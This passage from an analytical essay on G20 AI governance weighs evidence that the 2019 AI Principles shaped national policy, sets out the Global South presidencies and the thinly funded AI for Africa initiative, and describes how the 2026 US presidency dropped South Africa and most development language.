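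Several members now have laws that overlap with the 2019 Principles. The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Firms must also make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has similar provisions on notice and oversight, with small fines. Japan's 2025 law mostly organises the government's own AI strategy and asks companies to cooperate, with no penalties if they refuse. All three governments can reasonably claim to follow the Principles, so the Principles cannot explain why their laws are so different.

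The timing also weakens the case for crediting the G20 with Europe's AI legislation. An expert group that advised the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019, two months before ministers adopted the G20 Principles in Tsukuba. The guidelines already called for human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. Europe would probably have legislated without the G20, and may have had some influence on the Principles.

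Any effect the G20 has had should be easiest to see in members that had not already accepted the OECD's version of the Principles, which in 2019 included China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. On the Rome commitment, China and India scored +1, Indonesia and Russia 0, and South Africa −1. These results are too few and too mixed to show whether the G20 had an effect, and the G20 Research Group does not score similar countries outside the G20 for comparison.

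Other trackers do not solve the problem. The OECD keeps a public database of national AI policies and relates them to its principles, but governments supply much of the information. A strategy can appear there even if nobody has funded it or put it into practice. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, rates countries in its Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index. The index usefully separates endorsement of the OECD and G20 principles from implementation, but its researchers also depend heavily on what governments publish. Neither tracker is designed to establish what a government would have done without the G20.

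Defenders of the G20 can reply that documented compliance is the wrong test, because ideas often spread without leaving a record. An official who needs a programme for start-ups may copy one from the policy examples that G20 leaders welcomed in Rome without saying where it came from. Definitions also spread. Raina and Batra's report on New Delhi quotes the OECD's revised definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words. That influence is easy to trace, but it comes from the OECD, and the EU did not need the G20 to pass the definition on.

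The G20 may also do its work through other organisations. In allAfrica's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20*, a diplomat describes it as a "ginger group", one that stirs others into action, here bodies such as the United Nations that can take actionable decisions. If so, the UN resolution in Argentina's entry might be a result of the New Delhi summit as well as something convenient for the scorers to count. Showing that the summit influenced the resolution would require evidence from the people who negotiated it. The defenders' argument is a good reason not to treat missing evidence as proof of failure, but it does not show that the summit had this influence.

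### What members think of their own record

The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) draws on a survey that 20 of the 21 members answered, discussions among sherpas, and advice from an expert panel. Three-quarters of members named the 2019 AI Principles as a milestone. Two said that the Principles, together with a Japanese initiative on cross-border data flows, had influenced national policies. Only two members reported this, and governments have reasons to speak well of their own work, but their accounts are more direct evidence of influence than anything in the compliance scores.

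Members were less satisfied with what happens after summits. Thirty-five per cent thought the G20 had not implemented earlier commitments effectively. Fewer than half agreed that the rotating presidency and the troika had followed up on those commitments effectively. Several members wanted stronger monitoring, such as regular reviews by the working groups with help from international organisations.

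Some members warned against more monitoring, arguing that the G20 has been able to reach consensus precisely because its commitments are not binding. The expert panel feared that formal procedures would slow the G20 in a crisis. The report from the South African G20 Presidency recommended that members "consider" more regular reviews by working groups. It also recommended working closely with international organisations, partly so that regular monitoring and reporting would help members follow up on their commitments.

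The fear that monitoring would weaken consensus seems exaggerated, since the G20 Research Group has published scores for well over a decade and leaders have kept making hundreds of promises. Official monitoring would be different because governments would have to agree on the rules for judging themselves. On AI, they would have a strong incentive to choose a rule like the one used for New Delhi.

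Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, responded by comparing the members' opinions with scores from his group, which had been one of three outside partners in the review. Digital commitments averaged 75 per cent, against 71 per cent for all subjects, which fits the members' view that the digital economy belongs on the agenda. But the digital average comes from only 19 assessments, and the latest listed are from 2021.

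Kirton was more doubtful about the members' wish for fewer priorities and thinks the evidence, on balance, favours more commitments. Macroeconomic policy has had the most commitments and the highest compliance. Development fits that view less well, because it has had the second-most commitments but below-average compliance.

Kirton wants the next review, due in three to five years if members accept the recommendation, to use compliance evidence as well as opinions. On AI, that evidence would be more useful if the analysts followed one substantial commitment across several summits and judged it by the same rule each time. The Rome commitment to implement the AI Principles would be a natural choice, because its rule already requires money, laws and institutions.

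## Whether the G20 narrows the divide between richer and poorer countries

G20 leaders have promised to share the benefits of AI equitably, which would require giving poorer countries a larger say in the rules or a larger share of the computing power, data and skills that AI needs. The gap is wide. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, put internet use at 37 per cent in Africa, against 67 per cent worldwide, and note that the United States alone has almost half the world's data centres. From 2022 to 2025, developing countries gained a larger say in the G20's work on AI. There is much less evidence that they gained anything else, and in 2026 a new host dropped most of the subject.

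### Four presidencies from the Global South

Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa hosted the G20 in turn from 2022 to 2025. The Policy Innovation Lab's *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026) gives the fullest comparison of their digital work. Researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa wrote it with partners at the Technical University of Munich and a network of internet research centres. The table summarises its account of AI.

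| Presidency | How the host treated AI | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2022 | One emerging technology among several, for which countries first needed skills and data | A toolkit for measuring digital skills |
| India, 2023 | A priority in its own right, tied to the UN's development goals | A leaders' text reaffirming the 2019 Principles |
| Brazil, 2024 | A question of inequality and human rights | A toolkit for assessing a country's readiness for AI, and recommendations written with UNESCO |
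| South Africa, 2025 | A capability that African countries should build for themselves | The AI for Africa initiative and UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility |

The researchers' central finding is a "clear and rapid evolution" of the agenda. They collected G20 and T20 documents by hand, used AI tools under their supervision to help synthesise the material and draft the report, and checked the findings in calls with experts who had worked on the T20 under each presidency. The choice of documents limits the study more than the tools do, because declarations, toolkits and policy briefs show how the language changed but not whether any government used the toolkits.

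In places the study also does not clearly separate what think tanks proposed from what governments agreed. Its account of Brazil's agenda includes mandatory audits of high-risk systems and a publicly funded international laboratory (a "CERN for AI"), but leaders adopted neither in Rio.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the Bali summit of November 2022, and any host would have given AI more time after that. The G20's growing emphasis on inequality has more to do with which countries hosted. In the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, Konstantinos Komaitis observes that the earlier AI frameworks of the G7 and the OECD paid little attention to development. He calls the Johannesburg summit "a Global South diplomatic triumph" and rejects the view that China was the real winner, since India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia all helped shape the digital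 agenda.

Komaitis grants that G20 declarations are "nonbinding and often aspirational", but he thinks they matter because norms are "sticky", meaning that once a group of countries has settled the terms, even a powerful latecomer rarely changes them. The United States took over the presidency days later, which was a demanding test of his prediction.

The African Union's admission is a more durable gain because it does not depend on which country hosts the G20. Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the African Union Commission, said in her *Keynote Statement* to a conference in Cape Town in September 2025 that the union's place in the G20 was "not courtesy". She said that, as a full member, it was responsible for "co-authoring outcomes".

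### Who is still outside

Of the UN's 193 member states, 96 now have their own seat in the G20 or share one through the European Union or the African Union. The other 97 include Bangladesh, Pakistan, Vietnam and most of Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. More than fifty African governments share a single seat and have to settle their differences before they can use it.

Most of these countries also had no part in writing the 2019 Principles, which the G20 took from the OECD. Okolo and Raji argue that such frameworks are gaining influence without the participation of the countries they call the Global Majority, and that this exclusion could widen existing inequalities. They also describe an AI bill that passed its second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. The bill's list of ethical principles, unlike the OECD's, omits inclusive growth and sustainability.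 These are covered by the first of the G20's five principles, which deals most directly with inequality, though the legislature could have had many reasons for leaving them out.

Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman (2023) make the fullest case that AI governance shuts out poorer countries. Their T20 brief for India's presidency, *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*, argues that China, the European Union and the United States shape the rules to suit themselves, and that existing initiatives overlook experts from the Global South. They fault the G20 AI Principles for paying little attention to who gains from AI and who holds power over it.

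They nevertheless want the G20 to lead the reform. They revive the idea of a G20 coordinating committee on AI and also propose a Global South working group that would fund research partnerships, offer scholarships and give technical help. Countries outside the G20 and regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations would take part. They trust the G20 because of its record in finance, including its joint project with the OECD against tax avoidance by multinational companies.

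The tax project is an awkward precedent. More than 140 countries and territories eventually joined, but latecomers had to accept measures that G20 and OECD members had already written. Ahmed and colleagues instead want the Global South present both when members set up the committee and when it drafts standards. As with the earlier proposal for a committee, any member could refuse, including the three powers whose dominance this proposal is meant to reduce.

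South Africa's presidency shows how far a sympathetic host could get under these constraints. The Institute for Economic Justice, an activist think tank in Johannesburg, was an official partner of the country's sherpa team and sat in on the negotiations. *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*, by its researchers Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026), calls the presidency "a massive diplomatic success" but calls the declaration's treatment of AI "institutionally cautious and operationally weak". The paper welcomes the declaration's call to include developing countries in AI governance, but finds that leaders left out the Rio declaration's wording on bridging the digital divide and including workers.

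Ramburuth and colleagues count 52 mentions of Africa in the Johannesburg declaration, compared with 14 in Rio's, and 27 uses of "voluntary", compared with 8. These counts are a crude measure, partly because the Rio declaration was shorter. Rio's low count for "voluntary" may also have been the exception, since New Delhi's declaration used the word 30 times. A better reason for caution is that mentions of debt rose from 10 to 28, but leaders made no new commitment on debt relief.

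### AI for Africa and the assistance facility

South Africa's two main AI projects, the AI for Africa initiative and the Technology Policy Assistance Facility, were supposed to turn such language into help. The African Union and the South African presidency developed the initiative together and launched it in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, at a conference they hosted with UNESCO. Before the launch, the University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025) described the initiative as a "practical mechanism" for carrying out the G20's commitments and the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. The facility belongs to UNESCO, which set it up to advise governments inside and outside the G20 on AI policy.

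Nobody is obliged to pay for either. The G20 task force on AI issued a chair's statement that day which calls AI for Africa a "voluntary platform" and encourages "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources", but gives no budget or timetable. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the conference that it could offer legal support as new sources of finance "such as the AI for Africa Fund" were explored, so the fund did not yet exist. Haddadi closed by appealing for "the expected support" without naming a sum.

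Two months later, both projects were still mostly plans. After the Johannesburg summit, WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* described next steps in which UNESCO's facility would roll out its policy help and participants could join AI for Africa to share computing power, data and expertise.

Some money for African AI did appear around the same time. Britain announced a group of projects in response to the initiative, according to the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. One was an alliance to gather evidence on which uses of AI benefit society. J-PAL (2025), a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, put the alliance's budget at £2.75 million for Africa and Asia together. The British government was to contribute £1 million of that, according to iAfrica. Such research could stop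 governments from buying tools that don't work, but it doesn't supply the computing power that leaders mentioned in Johannesburg.

Larger sums came from outside the G20. Oloo reports in *Inside the UAE's $1B AI deal announced at the G20* that the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member, pledged $1 billion for AI infrastructure in Africa at the Johannesburg summit. The summit gave the Emirates a place to announce the pledge, but there is no sign that the money will go through AI for Africa. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February 2026. By October, UNDP (2026) was describing a mission to move it "from launch to delivery", but did not present it as a G20 project.

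By early December 2026, no delivery under AI for Africa or the assistance facility had come to light. There was no published budget or list of contributors, and no country was known to have gained computing power it had lacked before. UNESCO may well have advised governments without much publicity, and a year is a short time to build anything. Defenders can also point to the British projects as evidence that the initiative prompts others to give. But members never said how much they would contribute or by when, so nobody can show that they have fallen short. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* reports African founders' view that innovation "does not thrive on declarations" and depends on funding, computing power and customers.

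### The gap in enforceable rules

The divide also concerns the protection people have when someone uses AI on them. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed government policy in 135 countries on 17 topics, from children's rights to public procurement. It grouped countries by the UN's classification of developed and developing economies, and compared the results with the 2024 first edition.

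The gap between developed and developing countries in the average number of topics their policies covered grew from 5.7 to 6.4. The average rose from 8.2 to 11.1 in developed countries and from 2.5 to 4.7 in developing countries. The percentage increase was larger in developing countries, at 83 per cent compared with 35 per cent, but this comparison is misleading because they started from a much lower base.

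The gap is wider still for binding rules. Of the 76 gains in enforceability between the editions, 67 were in the Global North and nine in the Global South. The EU's AI Act alone accounts for 51 of the North's gains. Without it, the count would be 16 to nine, but the South would still be well behind because it has 98 of the 135 countries. When policies covered a topic, they included no binding rule in 78 per cent of cases in the developing world, compared with 42 per cent in the developed world.

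These figures measure the divide, not the G20's effect on it. Adams and colleagues did not ask whether any government had acted because of a G20 text, and their data stop on 30 September 2025, the day AI for Africa was launched. They single out Peru, the Kyrgyz Republic and Ethiopia as exceptions for binding rules. None of the three has its own seat in the G20, although Ethiopia belongs to the African Union, which does.

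In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, says he thinks poorer countries lack the bargaining power to adopt binding laws, because they depend on foreign companies for technology they can't yet replace. He disputes the usual explanation that these countries lack the skill to write such laws. If he is right, UNESCO's facility addresses the smaller problem, because advice helps a ministry draft a law but doesn't make it less afraid that a supplier will leave.

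### What survived in 2026

South Africa could not defend its projects under the next presidency because the United States excluded it from the G20. In June 2026 its high commissioner in New Delhi, Anil Sooklal, protested that no country had the right to change the group's makeup alone, and *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026) records that several other members disagreed with the American decision. By 30 October the American list for the Miami summit still left out South Africa and had added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called for South Africa to be invited, but its ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, said that his country had moved on. It would attend the G20's business forum in Washington in November and was already talking to Britain about 2027, as Daily Maverick's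 *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports.

The ministers' statement from Chapel Hill lists no attendees, but South Africa had suspended its G20 activities for the year, so it is very unlikely to have taken part. The African Union remained a member, and its states met in April to prepare, as the title of its *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa's 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026) indicates.

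The preparation had little visible effect on the Chapel Hill text, which dropped the previous year's language on African AI and did not mention a digital divide. The G20 ministers referred to developing countries only once, when they encouraged members to help those countries "develop and administer" rules on intellectual property. Good copyright law could protect African writers and musicians. But Okolo and Raji report that China and the United States hold about 84 per cent of AI patents, so stronger enforcement would mostly protect property owned outside Africa.

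The ministers allowed for "different levels of development" and encouraged members to promote access to secure AI models. They also listed compulsory technology transfer and "unnecessary data localization mandates" as trade barriers to address. South Africa had promoted "sovereign" AI that African countries would control themselves, and a government with that aim might well want to keep data within its borders. The position on technology transfer is less of a change than it seems, because the Johannesburg declaration had already limited such transfers to voluntary deals on agreed terms.

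The leaders' text may also omit poverty reduction. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, two anonymous delegates at the sherpas' meeting in late June said that American negotiators had pressed to remove language on the subject from the draft. The article does not report either delegate mentioning AI, and the draft may have changed since.

Within ten months, ministers at least had abandoned the norms that Komaitis thought would last. A later host could revive them, and South Africa appears to hope that Britain will. But the development agenda owed much to an unusual run of developing-country hosts, and no developing country is likely to hold the presidency again before 2029, because South Korea is due to follow Britain in 2028.

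### The United Nations as an alternative

Governments left out of the G20 have another place to discuss AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. The Dialogue's first meeting is set for Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states can take part, including the 97 not represented in the G20, and no host can exclude any of them. Ramburuth and colleagues want the UN at the centre of AI governance for this reason, and regret that leaders in Johannesburg recognised the UN's role only "alongside other relevant existing fora".

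A seat at the UN does not guarantee influence, since a small government may have no AI specialist to send. The Dialogue can't bind anyone either, and it faces American opposition. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The United States has been far more willing to negotiate in the G20, particularly as host.

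Poorer countries can speak for themselves at the UN, while the governments with most of the money and computing power have been more willing to make agreements in the G20. That would be a good reason to use both forums if G20 members paid for some of what the wider UN membership asked for, but on AI for Africa they have so far only encouraged one another to contribute.
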